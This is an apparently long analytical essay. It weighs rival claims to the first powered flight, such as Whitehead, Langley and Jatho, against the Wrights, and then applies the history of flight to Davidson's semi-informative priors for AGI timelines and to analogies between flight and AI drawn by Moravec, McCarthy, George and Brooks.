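Historians generally require a first flight to be powered, sustained and controlled. In practice, the arguments are about whether a flight met seven tests. The machine must carry a person, fly by its own power, and take off without help from a slope or launcher. It must keep itself up in level flight for longer than a hop, under the pilot's control. It must land no lower than it started, because a machine that comes down a slope may only be gliding. There must also be witnesses or records from the time.

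In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wrights themselves used the landing test to describe Orville's first flight. The test excluded Wilbur's downhill attempt of 14 December 1903, which the brothers did not count.

There is no agreed minimum distance for a sustained flight. Gibbs-Smith proposed a quarter of a mile through the air, but admitted that the criteria are partly a matter of opinion. By his standard, the first sustained flight was Wilbur's last one on 17 December, which covered about half a mile through the air. Orville's 12-second flight would not qualify because it covered only about 550 feet through the air.

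| Claim | Person aboard | Own power | Take-off without help | Sustained level flight | Control | Landed no lower | Evidence from the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du Temple, 1874 | Yes | Yes | No, ramp | No | None shown | No | Chanute found none |
| Ader, 1890 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, about 50 m | None | Yes | Weak |
| Maxim, 1894 | Yes | Yes | Ran on rails | No, guard rails held it | None | Yes, damaged | Good |
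| Whitehead, 1901 | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed, half a mile | Claimed | Claimed | A newspaper story |
| Pearse, March 1903 | Claimed | Claimed | Not known | No | No | Not known | None |
| Jatho, August–November 1903 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, 60 m at most | Disputed | Yes | His own notes |
| The Wrights, 17 December 1903 | Yes | Yes | Level rail, headwind | Yes, 59 seconds | Partial, no turns | Yes | Photograph, diary, witnesses |
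| Santos-Dumont, November 1906 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Brief, 220 m | Weak | Yes | Official observers |

Smithsonian magazine's *Yes, the Wright Brothers Really Were the First to Fly*, an article by the curator Tom Crouch, groups Maxim, Ader, Jatho and Augustus Herring, Chanute's former assistant, as serious experimenters who bounced less than 200 feet through the air. In 1906 Ader claimed that his *Avion III* had flown 1,000 feet in 1897, but the French War Ministry's report on the trials, published in 1910, refuted this.

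Karl Jatho, a public servant in Hanover, recorded hops of 18 metres in August 1903 and up to 60 metres by November. He gave up because he could not fly farther or higher, and noted "Motor weak". Four witnesses certified the August hop, but not until 1933. The evidence for Richard Pearse, in New Zealand, is poorer still. His supporters date a powered flight to 31 March 1903, but Crouch points out that Pearse himself remembered starting in 1904, after reading about the Wrights.

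Santos-Dumont's flight of October 1906 covered 60 metres, the same distance Jatho claimed. The main difference is that the Aéro-Club watched Santos-Dumont. His control was not much better than Jatho's. In both October and November, he landed because the machine had begun to roll and he could not stop it.

### The rail, the wind and the catapult

Many Brazilians credit Santos-Dumont with the first flight because his machine took off on wheels. They object that the Wrights used a rail, a headwind and later a catapult, but these three objections differ in strength.

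A level rail supplies no energy. It does the job of a smooth runway, which the Wrights did not have on the sand at Kitty Hawk.

The headwind did help. In calm air the engine would have had to bring the 750-pound machine up to about 31 miles per hour over the ground, instead of 7 or 8:

energy needed = 750 × 45.5² ÷ (2 × 32.2) = about 24,000 foot-pounds

shortest run = 24,000 ÷ 130 pounds of thrust = about 185 feet

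The true run would have been longer, because drag and friction use up some of the thrust. The Wrights' rail was 60 feet long, so they needed the wind to take off from it, but not to stay up. Ruling out strong headwinds would only move their first flight to 1904, when they sometimes took off from a longer track in light winds.

The brothers had no catapult in 1903, so it has no bearing on that year's flights. A strict rule about take-off would disqualify the many flights they launched with one in 1904 and 1905, though the catapult contributed very little to the long ones. Its falling weight released about as much energy as ten horsepower supplies in three seconds, and the longest flight of 1905 lasted more than half an hour.

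### Gustave Whitehead

If Gustave Whitehead's supporters are right, he met every criterion for the first flight more than two years before the Wrights, except that his flights were poorly documented. The dispute is therefore about the evidence and hardly about how to define flight.

Whitehead was a German-born mechanic who settled in Bridgeport, Connecticut, and built engines and bat-winged machines. On 18 August 1901 the weekly *Bridgeport Herald* printed an unsigned story, apparently by an eyewitness, that he had flown half a mile at dawn on 14 August in a machine called No. 21. According to the story, he reached 50 feet and steered round some trees by leaning to one side. Newspapers around the world repeated the story without adding anything new.

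Leaning was a poor way to steer No. 21. Its 36-foot span, nearly that of the hypothetical powered machine described earlier, was too wide for a pilot to balance by shifting his weight. In still air at dawn, a lean might start a gentle turn, but the pilot would have little control left if anything went wrong.

The *Herald* named two witnesses. One of them, James Dickie, swore in 1937 that he had not been there and did not remember hearing of any Whitehead machine that flew. William O'Dwyer, an Air Force reserve officer who investigated the case for decades, replied that Dickie bore Whitehead a grudge over unpaid work. A grudge would be a reason to doubt Dickie's denial, but it would not be evidence that he saw the flight. Researchers never found the other man, Andrew Cellie. O'Dwyer thought the newspaper had misspelled the name of a neighbour who used to say he had been present.

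Whitehead soon claimed much longer flights. In letters to the magazine *American Inventor*, he described flying two miles and then seven miles over Long Island Sound in January 1902. He promised photographs of the machine in the air that spring, but the magazine never received any. According to Crouch, a Bridgeport newspaper reported days after his account appeared that his 1901 and 1902 machines had both failed.

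Most of the witness statements date from the 1930s, when the writer Stella Randolph collected affidavits from 14 people. Ten described flights of anywhere from a few feet to more than a mile, and four had seen none. O'Dwyer and his helpers later interviewed about 30 people, and 20 said they had seen flights. Crouch replies that at least one witness had received payment and that other memories were demonstrably false.

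Scientific American offers a plausible explanation for what many people remembered, based on its own report of September 1903. Whitehead took off into the wind while an assistant ran ahead pulling the machine with a rope, and in one test with the motor running he skimmed along for about 350 yards, 3 to 16 feet above the ground. A neighbour who saw this could honestly have remembered it as a flight thirty years later. This does not explain the account of Junius Harworth, one of Whitehead's boy helpers, who swore to a flight of a mile and a half at 200 feet. But a flight that long and high would need better evidence than one man's recollection in 1934.

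Nobody has produced a photograph of Whitehead in powered flight. A 1906 exhibition in New York included a blurred picture of one of his machines in the air. The machine was probably a model, because *Scientific American* reported then that the exhibition had no photographs of man-carrying machines in flight. In 2013 John Brown, an Australian researcher, enlarged a photograph of the exhibition room and believed he could see No. 21 flying in a picture on the wall. Carroll Gray, another researcher, matched the picture to one of John Montgomery's gliders, hanging between trees in a California park.

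Brown's research persuaded Paul Jackson, the editor of the reference annual *Jane's All the World's Aircraft*, who declared in a March 2013 editorial that Whitehead was the first to fly. The owner of *Jane's* later said that the editorial was Jackson's view and not the publisher's. *Wright Brothers Flight Legacy Hits New Turbulence* (Liotta, 2013) reports Jackson's complaint that arguments over witnesses had been a diversion, and his conviction, on the engineering alone, that the aircraft "was capable of flight". That would not prove that it flew, and replicas cannot settle the question either. Andy Kosch, a Connecticut teacher, reported flying one about 330 feet in 1986, and a German team flew another 500 metres in 1998, but both had modern engines and other changes.

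Connecticut's governor signed a law in June 2013 that recognised Whitehead as the first person to achieve powered flight. The Royal Aeronautical Society said the available evidence did not support the claim. *Scientific American* also replied, because Whitehead's supporters had been quoting a sentence from its issue of 24 November 1906 that credited him with flying a short distance in 1901. The sentence also credits Herring, Maxim, Ader and the Wrights with short flights, and adds that nobody had yet demonstrated a practical machine. On its own, it gives Whitehead and the Wrights equal credit, but only the Wrights left notebooks, letters and photographs that support their account at each step.

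*Scientific American* was not a neutral source on Whitehead, because Stanley Beach, the editor's son and the writer of many of its aviation articles, had arranged money for Whitehead's experiments. Beach later said he did not believe any of Whitehead's machines had left the ground under their own power. Whitehead's critics often quote this statement, but it deserves less weight than they give it because a close friend of Orville Wright helped edit it.

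Crouch's most convincing argument is that Whitehead went on to build powered machines for other people until 1908, but none of them flew and none resembled No. 21. Someone who had flown seven miles in 1902 would have had strong reason to keep the design and show it to a buyer.

The campaign has continued without much new evidence. In 2017, FLYING's *Connecticut Towns Honor Gustave Whitehead, Reigniting ‘First in Flight’ Debate* reported that Bridgeport and Fairfield had declared 14 August Gustave Whitehead Day. Surran (2026), in *Made in Connecticut*, reported that Kosch was still citing the *Herald* story in August 2026 and asked that Whitehead get "a little bit of credit".

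### Langley's machine flies, after alterations

The Smithsonian Institution backed a different rival, its former head Samuel Langley. In January 1914 Glenn Curtiss lost an appeal in the Wrights' patent suit. That spring Charles Walcott, Langley's successor, sent the remains of Langley's Aerodrome to Curtiss's factory at Hammondsport, New York. Engler (2015) explains in *Politically Incorrect* that Walcott wanted to restore Langley's reputation and the Smithsonian's, while Curtiss needed proof that someone had built a workable aeroplane before the Wrights, which would weaken their patent. The Smithsonian's representative, Albert Zahm, had been an expert witness for Curtiss.

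On 28 May 1914 the rebuilt machine rose from a lake on floats and travelled about 150 feet. With Langley's engine, it never stayed up for more than about five seconds. Curtiss had also changed much more than the launching gear. Abbot (1942), in *The 1914 Tests Of The Langley "Aerodrome"*, prints a comparison by Orville Wright with 35 entries, including these:

| | Langley, 1903 | Curtiss, May–June 1914 |
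|---|---|---|
| Wing area | 1,040 sq ft | 988 sq ft |
| Camber | 1 in 12 | 1 in 18 |
| Wing ribs | Hollow | Mostly solid |
| Posts below each pair of wings | One, well ahead of the main spar | Four, braced under the main spar |
| Control of roll | Upward slope of the wings | The same slope, plus a movable rudder |
| Control of pitch | Hand wheel for slow adjustment | Curtiss's standard elevator control |
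| Ignition | Dry batteries | Magneto |
| Weight with pilot | 850 lb | 1,170 lb |

The new bracing mattered most, because the wings had twisted or collapsed in both launches of 1903. In June 1915 the team replaced the stronger supports of the rear wings with a post like Langley's, and the wings collapsed again. This is the best evidence from Hammondsport about the original machine, and it suggests that its structure was too weak. Lorenzo Auriti and James DeLaurier of the University of Toronto reached the same conclusion in 2004 after testing model wings in a wind tunnel.

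However, the five-second hops do not show that Langley had too little power, because by 1914 the old engine produced only about two thirds of its original power. Thrust had dropped from 450 pounds to 300 while the machine had gained 320 pounds, which reduced thrust from 53% of the weight to 26%. With an 80-horsepower Curtiss engine, the machine eventually flew up to 20 miles.

The Smithsonian nevertheless repeatedly claimed in print that the trials had vindicated Langley, and it labelled the Aerodrome the first man-carrying aeroplane "capable of sustained free flight". Orville protested for years, and in 1928 he sent the 1903 aeroplane to the Science Museum in London. That year the Smithsonian's new secretary, Charles Abbot, tried to end the quarrel with *The Relations Between the Smithsonian Institution and the Wright Brothers*, but it did not satisfy Orville. According to Engler, the paper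 treated the Aerodrome's ability to fly as a matter of opinion.

Abbot relented in October 1942 and published Orville's list. He expressed regret for the earlier statements and accepted that the 1914 flights did not justify them. He did not concede that Langley's 1903 machine had been unable to fly, and left that question to experts.

### Does the contract bias the museum?

Orville died in January 1948, and his executors sold the aeroplane to the Smithsonian for one dollar. Their condition, quoted in *The Wright-Smithsonian Contract* (Crouch, 2013), bars the Smithsonian from publishing or displaying a statement that any earlier aircraft "was capable of carrying a man under its own power in controlled flight". If it does, the aeroplane goes back to the sellers.

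Critics are right that this creates a conflict of interest. The clause makes no exception for new evidence, so the museum could lose its most famous exhibit for correctly recognising an earlier flight. Crouch writes that he can only hope he and his colleagues would have the courage to accept the loss. Engler's *Just Whose Conspiracy Is This?* (2013) defends the museum but concedes that the contract discourages it from recognising anyone before the Wrights.

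Engler also says that the contract had nothing to do with Whitehead, which may be too strong. The executors were mainly worried about Langley, but Orville had published an attack on the Whitehead story in 1945, so they probably knew of that claim too. The charge of secrecy is harder to judge. O'Dwyer got a copy of the contract in the 1970s with the help of a senator and the Freedom of Information Act, and said that a curator had earlier denied it existed. Crouch replies that the contract is not secret and that he has sent out many copies.

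Gibbs-Smith, the Royal Aeronautical Society and *Scientific American* are not bound by the contract, and all rejected Whitehead's claim. Dickie's denial came before the contract was signed in 1948, and no photograph of the claimed flight had been found by then either. The contract is a good reason not to rely on the Smithsonian's word alone, but the case against Whitehead is just as strong without the Smithsonian.

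Whitehead's supporters have also imposed restrictions. Engler quotes an agreement between Randolph and O'Dwyer that closed Whitehead's papers to anyone who apparently intended to discredit him. A later agreement demanded 60% of the royalties from authors who used the papers. Unlike the contract with the Wrights' estate, which limits what one institution may publish, these agreements keep sceptics from examining the evidence at all.

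### How far the date moves

| Rule | First to meet it | Date | Change from December 1903 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hop after a downhill run counts | Du Temple, if he left the ground | 1874 | 29 years earlier |
| A hop from level ground counts | Ader | October 1890 | 13 years earlier |
| No pilot needed | Langley's model | May 1896 | 7 years 7 months earlier |
| One newspaper story and late memories are enough | Whitehead | August 1901 | 2 years 4 months earlier |
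| A quarter of a mile through the air | Wilbur Wright | December 1903 | None |
| A full circle | Wilbur Wright | September 1904 | 9 months later |
| Wheels, official observers and more than 100 metres | Santos-Dumont | November 1906 | 2 years 11 months later |

Neither Pearse nor Jatho was first under any of these rules. A rule loose enough to include their hops would also include Ader's, 13 years earlier. Even if one of them had flown properly, the date of the first flight would be less than nine months earlier.

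Counting hops or unmanned models changes the date of the first flight by 7 to 29 years, but neither is the same achievement as carrying a person in sustained, controlled flight. Rival claims to that achievement change the date by less than three years in either direction. Of the earliest and latest dates claimed, only the latest rests on flights that certainly took place.

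## How long it took: choosing the start and the end

Heavier-than-air flight took 4 to 120 years, depending on when the count starts. Choosing an end later than 1903, when the Wrights made their first powered flights, adds at most five years. They had their first practical aeroplane in 1905, and Wilbur flew publicly in France in 1908.

| Start | What happened | Years to 1903 | To 1905 | To 1908 |
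|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1783 | Balloons first carried people | 120 | 122 | 125 |
| 1799 | Cayley sketched a fixed-wing machine | 104 | 106 | 109 |
| 1809 | Cayley began to publish *On Aerial Navigation* | 94 | 96 | 99 |
| 1843 | Henson's partners promoted an air transport company | 60 | 62 | 65 |
| 1866 | The Aeronautical Society of Great Britain was founded | 37 | 39 | 42 |
| 1889 | Lilienthal published his wing measurements | 14 | 16 | 19 |
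| 1899 | The Wrights began work | 4 | 6 | 9 |

Five years hardly changes a wait of 94 years, but it more than doubles a wait of four.

### What each start assumes

If we start in 1783, we count from when people had the goal in mind. Balloons had put people in the air, and some of them, like Blanchard, immediately tried to steer with wings. But the wish to fly is much older, and reviewers of Coefficient Giving's study of AGI forecasts suggested counting from the ancient Greeks to the Wrights, a span of more than 2,000 years. For nearly all of that time, hardly anyone did work that could have solved the problem, so the length of the wait is weak evidence of how hard the problem was.

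Starting in 1799 or 1809 means counting from when somebody first stated the problem correctly. The later date is better, because Cayley's silver disc stayed unknown until 1925, while anyone could read his 1809 paper, which explained how to separate lift from thrust and calculate the power required. However, Cayley thought only propulsion was left to solve, and he described no way to control roll. By a strict standard, nobody stated the problem correctly until the 1890s, when Lilienthal and Chanute put balance first.

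Counting from 1843 means starting with the first attempt to turn flight into a business. Henson had specified the wings, weight and engine of a full-size machine, and his partners were asking the public for money. But they never raised it, and nobody kept a comparable project going through the following decades.

By 1866 the study of flight was an organised field, with a society that held meetings and published reports. This is weak evidence of sustained effort, because interest soon faded.

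The case for starting in 1889 is that serious experiment began around then. Lilienthal published systematic data on wings, Maxim, Hargrave and Langley had recently taken up the subject, and engines were becoming light enough for flight. But Cayley had measured lift on a whirling arm in 1804, so the same reasoning could justify a much earlier start. Starting in 1889 also leaves out the earlier work that the experimenters of the 1890s relied on.

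The Wright brothers' project took four years, starting in 1899. That was how quickly two capable people could finish the job once others had supplied engines, trussed wings and a record of failures. It is a poor guide to how long a new project will take, because nobody in 1899 could have known that the Wrights would succeed and that Langley would fail after 16 years of work.

To compare flight with an unfinished project, a forecaster needs a way to choose the starting date without knowing the outcome. This excludes 1899. It also favours 1866 over 1889, because anyone at the time could see that a society had been founded, while the experiments of 1889 stand out mainly because of what followed.

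### A formula for years of failure

In a 2021 study for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson had to choose a start date for AGI research because his method estimates the chance of success mainly from how long people have been trying. In its simplest version, each calendar year of sustained research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and each failure lowers the forecaster's estimate of that chance.

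He began with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that a few sunrises don't make the next one certain. For an invention that has failed n times in a row, it gives

chance of success in the next trial = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

Before the first trial, the estimated chance of success is 1/2. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a chapter on forecasting, points out that the same reasoning would have given the first American president an even chance of resigning. For AGI, it implies a 91% chance of success within the first ten years of research. That figure assumes one-year trials, and it falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

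Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort. If this is 1/N, and the imaginary record contains v successes, it must contain v × N trials in all. After n real failures, the share of successes in the combined record is

v ÷ (v × N + n) = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

This is the estimated chance for the next year. A larger v makes the forecaster slower to learn from failure. A hundred failures reduce an initial estimate of 1/100 to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1. When v is 1, the estimate is 1 ÷ (N + n), and Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.

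To choose N for AGI, he looked at several reference classes. Ambitious technologies that a scientific field was trying to build suggested a first-trial probability between 1/300 and 1/50. Inventions that transformed work and society suggested less than 1/130, and the mathematical conjectures mentioned earlier gave about 1/170. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and called all the arguments for it fairly weak. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explanation of the method, gives his first-trial probability as 4%. That is actually the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1/300.)

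### Flight on Davidson's list

*Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* includes Davidson's list of ambitious technologies, which counts flight only from about 1900 to the Moon landing, some 69 years, and so leaves out the period from Cayley to about 1900. The average for the whole list is 78 years, and Davidson uses it to derive a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50, before allowing for failed projects.

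Correcting the flight entry would make little difference to the average of the main study's eleven examples. If flight took 94 years, from 1809 to 1903, the average rises to about 80 years. If it took 14, from 1889, the average falls to about 73. Only an ancient start would change the average much. With 2,300 years for flight, it would be about 280, though the median would rise by only a few years from 75.

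A more serious problem is that several entries don't measure the wait for an invention. The computer entry starts with the first general-purpose digital machine in 1945 and ends in 2015, when more than three billion people used the internet. The steam entry starts with the first commercial engine in 1712. Both counts start after the invention, so their length reflects how fast the technology spread. The average of 78 years is therefore weak evidence about how long an invention takes to arrive.

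### Flight as seen from 1902

At the end of 1902, a forecaster who counted from the start of 1809 would have seen 94 years of failure, and one who counted from 1889 would have seen 14. With v set to 1, the formula gives the chance of flight in 1903 directly. Multiplying the chances of failure for ten successive years gives

chance of success within ten years = 10 ÷ (N + n + 9)

| First-trial probability | Chance in 1903, counting from 1809 | Counting from 1889 | Chance by the end of 1912, counting from 1809 | Counting from 1889 |
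|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/96, or 1.0% | 1/16, or 6.3% | 9.5% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 1/194, or 0.52% | 1/114, or 0.88% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1,094, or 0.09% | 1/1,014, or 0.10% | 0.91% | 0.98% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/2, the later start makes success in 1903 six times as likely. With 1/100 it makes success 1.7 times as likely, and with 1/1000 only 8% more likely. The start date matters a lot when the number of failed years is much larger than N, because the estimate then depends mainly on that number. When N is much larger, as with 1000, even 94 failed years barely lower the estimate, so the start date hardly matters.

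If the count starts in antiquity, any reasonable first-trial probability gives nearly the same forecast. After 2,300 years of failure, the chance of success in 1903 is about 0.04%, whether the forecaster began with 1/2 or 1/100.

An earlier start also has the same effect as a lower first-trial probability. The 80 years from 1809 to 1889 add 80 to N, so a forecaster who starts in 1809 with 1/100 makes the same predictions from 1889 onwards as one who starts in 1889 with 1/180. Two people who disagree about whether to count from Cayley may really disagree about how hard flight should have looked in 1889.

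### The chance was not constant

The formula wrongly assumes that success was as likely in 1810 as in 1902. Before about 1890 engines were too heavy, so the chance of success in any year was close to zero. By the end of 1902 experimenters had light petrol engines, and the Wrights had a glider they could control in pitch, roll and yaw. The chance of success was rising steeply, but the formula lowers its estimate after every failed year.

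Davidson accepts that a constant chance is unrealistic. He deliberately leaves out evidence about progress to get a starting estimate that a forecaster can adjust. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In those models, the annual chance starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades, their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple formula's.

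This agreement depends on the forecaster not knowing how many steps remain. Anyone who had watched the Wrights glide in the autumn of 1902 knew that their wings and control worked well enough for gliding, and that the main remaining step was to add an engine and propellers. That person should have given 1903 a much higher chance than any in the table.

For events with clear precursors, Davidson suggests forecasting when the precursors will appear instead. A forecaster can rule out a colony on Mars next year, for example, because nobody has made the necessary preparations. Lilienthal's glides and Langley's 1896 models were precursors of flight. The formula would therefore have been more useful in 1850, when there was less direct evidence, than in 1902.

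### Counting work instead of years

Counting each year equally also ignores how few people were working on flight in Cayley's time. Davidson defines a trial as a year of sustained effort by a serious research field, so many of the years between 1809 and 1866 probably shouldn't count.

One alternative is to measure each wait by the work done. If effort grew by 6% a year, as patents suggest, the total from each start to the end of 1902 can be expressed in years of work at the 1902 rate:

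work = (1 − 1.06⁻ⁿ) × 1.06 ÷ 0.06

| Start | Calendar years to the end of 1902 | Years of work at the 1902 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1783 | 120 | 17.7 |
| 1799 | 104 | 17.6 |
| 1809 | 94 | 17.6 |
| 1843 | 60 | 17.1 |
| 1866 | 37 | 15.6 |
| 1889 | 14 | 9.9 |
| 1899 | 4 | 3.7 |

The first four starting points span 60 years, but they differ by only about half a year of work, so by this measure it hardly matters whether the count starts with balloons, Cayley or Henson. The figures before 1880 are extrapolations, but they would have to be badly wrong to change this conclusion.

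The forecasts also move closer together when trials are measured by work instead of calendar years. If one trial is the amount of work done in 1902, and the first-trial probability is still 1/2, the chance of success in the next trial is 5.1% with a start in 1809 and 8.4% with a start in 1889. With one trial per calendar year, the chances are 1.0% and 6.3%.

Davidson instead defines a trial as a 1% increase in all the work done so far, so each trial takes more work than the one before. He prefers this because he doesn't know even roughly how much work AGI needs, and because further research usually brings diminishing returns. If every researcher-year had the same chance of success, nearly all the probability in a fast-growing field would fall within about twenty years.

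If each 1% increase in total work counts as one trial, steady growth produces the same number of trials every year. Growth of 6% a year gives about six trials annually, in both Cayley's time and the Wrights'. Davidson also sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at a typical rate gets the same forecast as it would if trials were counted in calendar years. Flight patents grew about as fast as other patents until 1905, so flight would need little or no adjustment under his method.

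AI is different because research on it has grown unusually fast. Davidson compared growth of about 11% a year in AI papers with 4.3% in American research generally. Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years raised his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting the computing power used to train the largest AI systems raised it to 15%.

Measuring effort by the amount of work done makes the early decades of flight almost irrelevant, while measuring it by percentage increases gives them as much weight as the 1890s. Using percentages has some merit, because Cayley, working almost alone, settled the basic layout of the aeroplane. But it would also give full weight to decades in which very little happened.

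### One case, and only a success

Flight is a single case, so it can't determine the first-trial probability precisely. Counted from 1809, the record is 94 failures followed by a success. Under the formula, that record is most likely when the first-trial probability is about 1/95, but any value between 1/18 and 1/550 makes it at least half as likely as 1/95 does. If the count starts in 1889, the best estimate is about 1/15. Both estimates are roughly one divided by the length of the wait in years, so they mostly reflect the start date the forecaster chose.

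Forecasters also know about flight because it succeeded. Suppose people had pursued three other ambitions for 94 years each and achieved none. The record would then be one success in 376 years of trying, a quarter of the rate that flight alone suggests. The reviewers of Davidson's study named real candidates, including immortality, teleportation and cheaply turning lead into gold. None of these has been achieved, so nobody knows how long they take.

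In *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, Davidson divides his conservative first-trial probability by three to allow for missing failures. That is better than ignoring them, but the factor is a guess. A better estimate would need a list of ambitions drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed.

### Starting AI in 1956

For AI, Davidson mainly uses a start date of 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field. This counts from when the field became organised, as a start date of 1866 does for flight. He also tests 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy as much computing power as he thinks a human brain has; 1945, for the first digital computer; 1650, when philosophers began trying to express rational thought in symbols; and 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work.

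| Start | Chance of AGI by 2036 if the first-trial probability is 1/1000 | If it is 1/300 | If it is 1/100 | If it is 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.23% |
| 1650 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 1945 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 8.4% | 11% |
| 1956 | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 2000 | 1.5% | 4.8% | 12% | 19% |

The pattern is the same as for flight. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 adds only 0.6 percentage points to the probability of AGI if the first-trial probability is 1/300, but seven if it is 1/50. A start in 5000 BC makes AGI look very unlikely at any first-trial probability, because it adds about 7,000 years of failure.

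Davidson calls that last result misleading, since technology advanced much more slowly in ancient times. When he weights each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% to 5%, about half the figure for a 1956 start.

All these forecasts assume only that nobody had built AGI by 2020. They don't account for what AI systems could do then or have learned to do since. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar version with a 1956 start and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 2.6% chance that someone will build it in the following ten years, however much AI has improved.

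## The comparison of flight with artificial general intelligence, 1976–2026

Davidson put flight on a list and asked only how long it took. Other writers have compared flight with AI part by part, matching computing power to the engine and the human brain to the bird. These comparisons can go wrong because the matched parts aren't alike, or because the writer has the history of flight wrong.

### Moravec and the shingle

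Hans Moravec worked on computer vision at Stanford University in the 1970s and decided that his computers were far too slow. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay he revised in 1978, estimated the shortfall from human eyesight. He reckoned that the visual system performs about a thousand simple operations on each image, such as picking out edges, and handles ten images a second. That makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a picture of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research, needed at least 160 seconds for one:

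shortfall = 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

He cut this to about 100,000 in case a computer could skip some of the work. He thought electronics could close even a million-fold gap in ten years, and hoped machines might equal people by the next decade.

The 1978 version of Moravec's argument compares the need for computing power with the need for power in flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but without enough power it was "heartbreakingly difficult", as with Langley's steam-powered aircraft. Moravec argued that with enough power even a shingle will fly. He thought AI researchers were wasting effort on clever shortcuts because their machines were weak, and that they should get something crude working first and refine it later.

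Langley is a poor example. His steam models flew more than half a mile, and his full-size machine had over four times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' but still fell into the river. Santos-Dumont fits the argument much better, since he got a very inefficient aeroplane into the air in 1906 with a 50-horsepower engine. The advice to start with something crude is partly right. The Wrights learned from bad aircraft, but these were gliders, and the brothers refined the wings before they built an engine.

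John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, had answered Moravec's draft in May 1976 with *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, which does not mention flight. He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and he thought existing computers could achieve it if people knew how to program them. He allowed that the shortest path might still include Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power.

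McCarthy also proposed testing on a single picture whether brute force could solve vision. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if brute force worked, he should have been able to demonstrate it.

Computing differs from flight in that a slow computer can run the same program as a fast one, given enough memory and time, whereas an aeroplane with half the power it needs can't take off. If one computer is a million times faster than another, a second of its work takes the slower one 11.6 days, which is long but still practical for a demonstration. A lack of engine power therefore fully explains why such an aeroplane can't fly, but slow hardware can't fully explain why nobody knows how to write a program.

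Moravec's partial answer was that researchers with fast machines can try many ideas and keep the ones that work, whereas they learn little from one trial every 11 days. Later experience gave him considerable support, though not on timing. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation were the most effective by a large margin. But researchers had to invent those methods, as McCarthy had expected.

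### "Engineers don't study birds"

Writers have also used flight to argue about whether AI should imitate the brain. The British computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes argued against imitation in a lecture printed in January 1968. In a passage quoted on AZ Quotes, he wrote that animals had usually misled engineers who looked to them for ideas, and gave flapping flying machines as his example.

That is fair to the inventors before Cayley, but it is mostly wrong from Cayley onward, since he, Wenham and the Wrights all took useful ideas about wings from birds.

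George (2017), in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, finds it ironic that people cite aeroplanes as a reason to ignore biology, since in his view people learned that flapping was unnecessary by watching eagles soar. He gives no evidence for this claim, but Wilbur Wright did reason this way when he told Chanute that soaring birds manage without a motor. George also describes a comic strip in which a flight researcher ignores birds, sets a numerical goal for flight, and ends up with a catapult, which is useful and throws things a long way but doesn't fly.

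The catapult stands for AI systems that do well on a narrow test. George's team tested a program that played the video game *Breakout* at "human level" and found that just changing the screen's brightness ruined its play. He wanted to reserve the phrase for systems that learn from few examples and can handle conditions and tasks they were not trained on.

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest answer to the saying. It points out that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and cites Lilienthal's book. It also argues that the two fields have different goals, since aeronautical engineers do not aim for "bird-level" flight, while many AI researchers do aim for human-level intelligence. An engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would be wise to study birds closely.

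Later engineering supports this. *Biological Engineering* (2025) notes that fixed-wing aircraft are far faster and larger than flying animals but still hover and manoeuvre poorly, and that small flapping machines modelled on animals are now more precise and energy-efficient.

Still, studying birds did not tell inventors which features to copy. They could do without flapping, but camber mattered, and they needed whirling arms and wind tunnels to find out how much. Brain researchers have the same difficulty. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) calls language models ghosts and suggests that they are to animals as planes are to birds. In an interview excerpted by Willison (2025), he said he hesitates to take inspiration from brains because a very different process made them. But evolution also made birds' wings, and their arch still worked when Lilienthal built it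 from cloth and wood.

### Brooks and the Moon

The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses flight to argue that human-level AI is very far off. His essay *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, which seems to date from 2020, compares AI research from 1956 onwards to balloons, tethered kites and gliders. It compares the later arrival of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, to the arrival of an engine light enough for flight. Brooks expects such AI to change the world as much as aeroplanes did, and to look as dangerous in hindsight as the aeroplanes of 1910.

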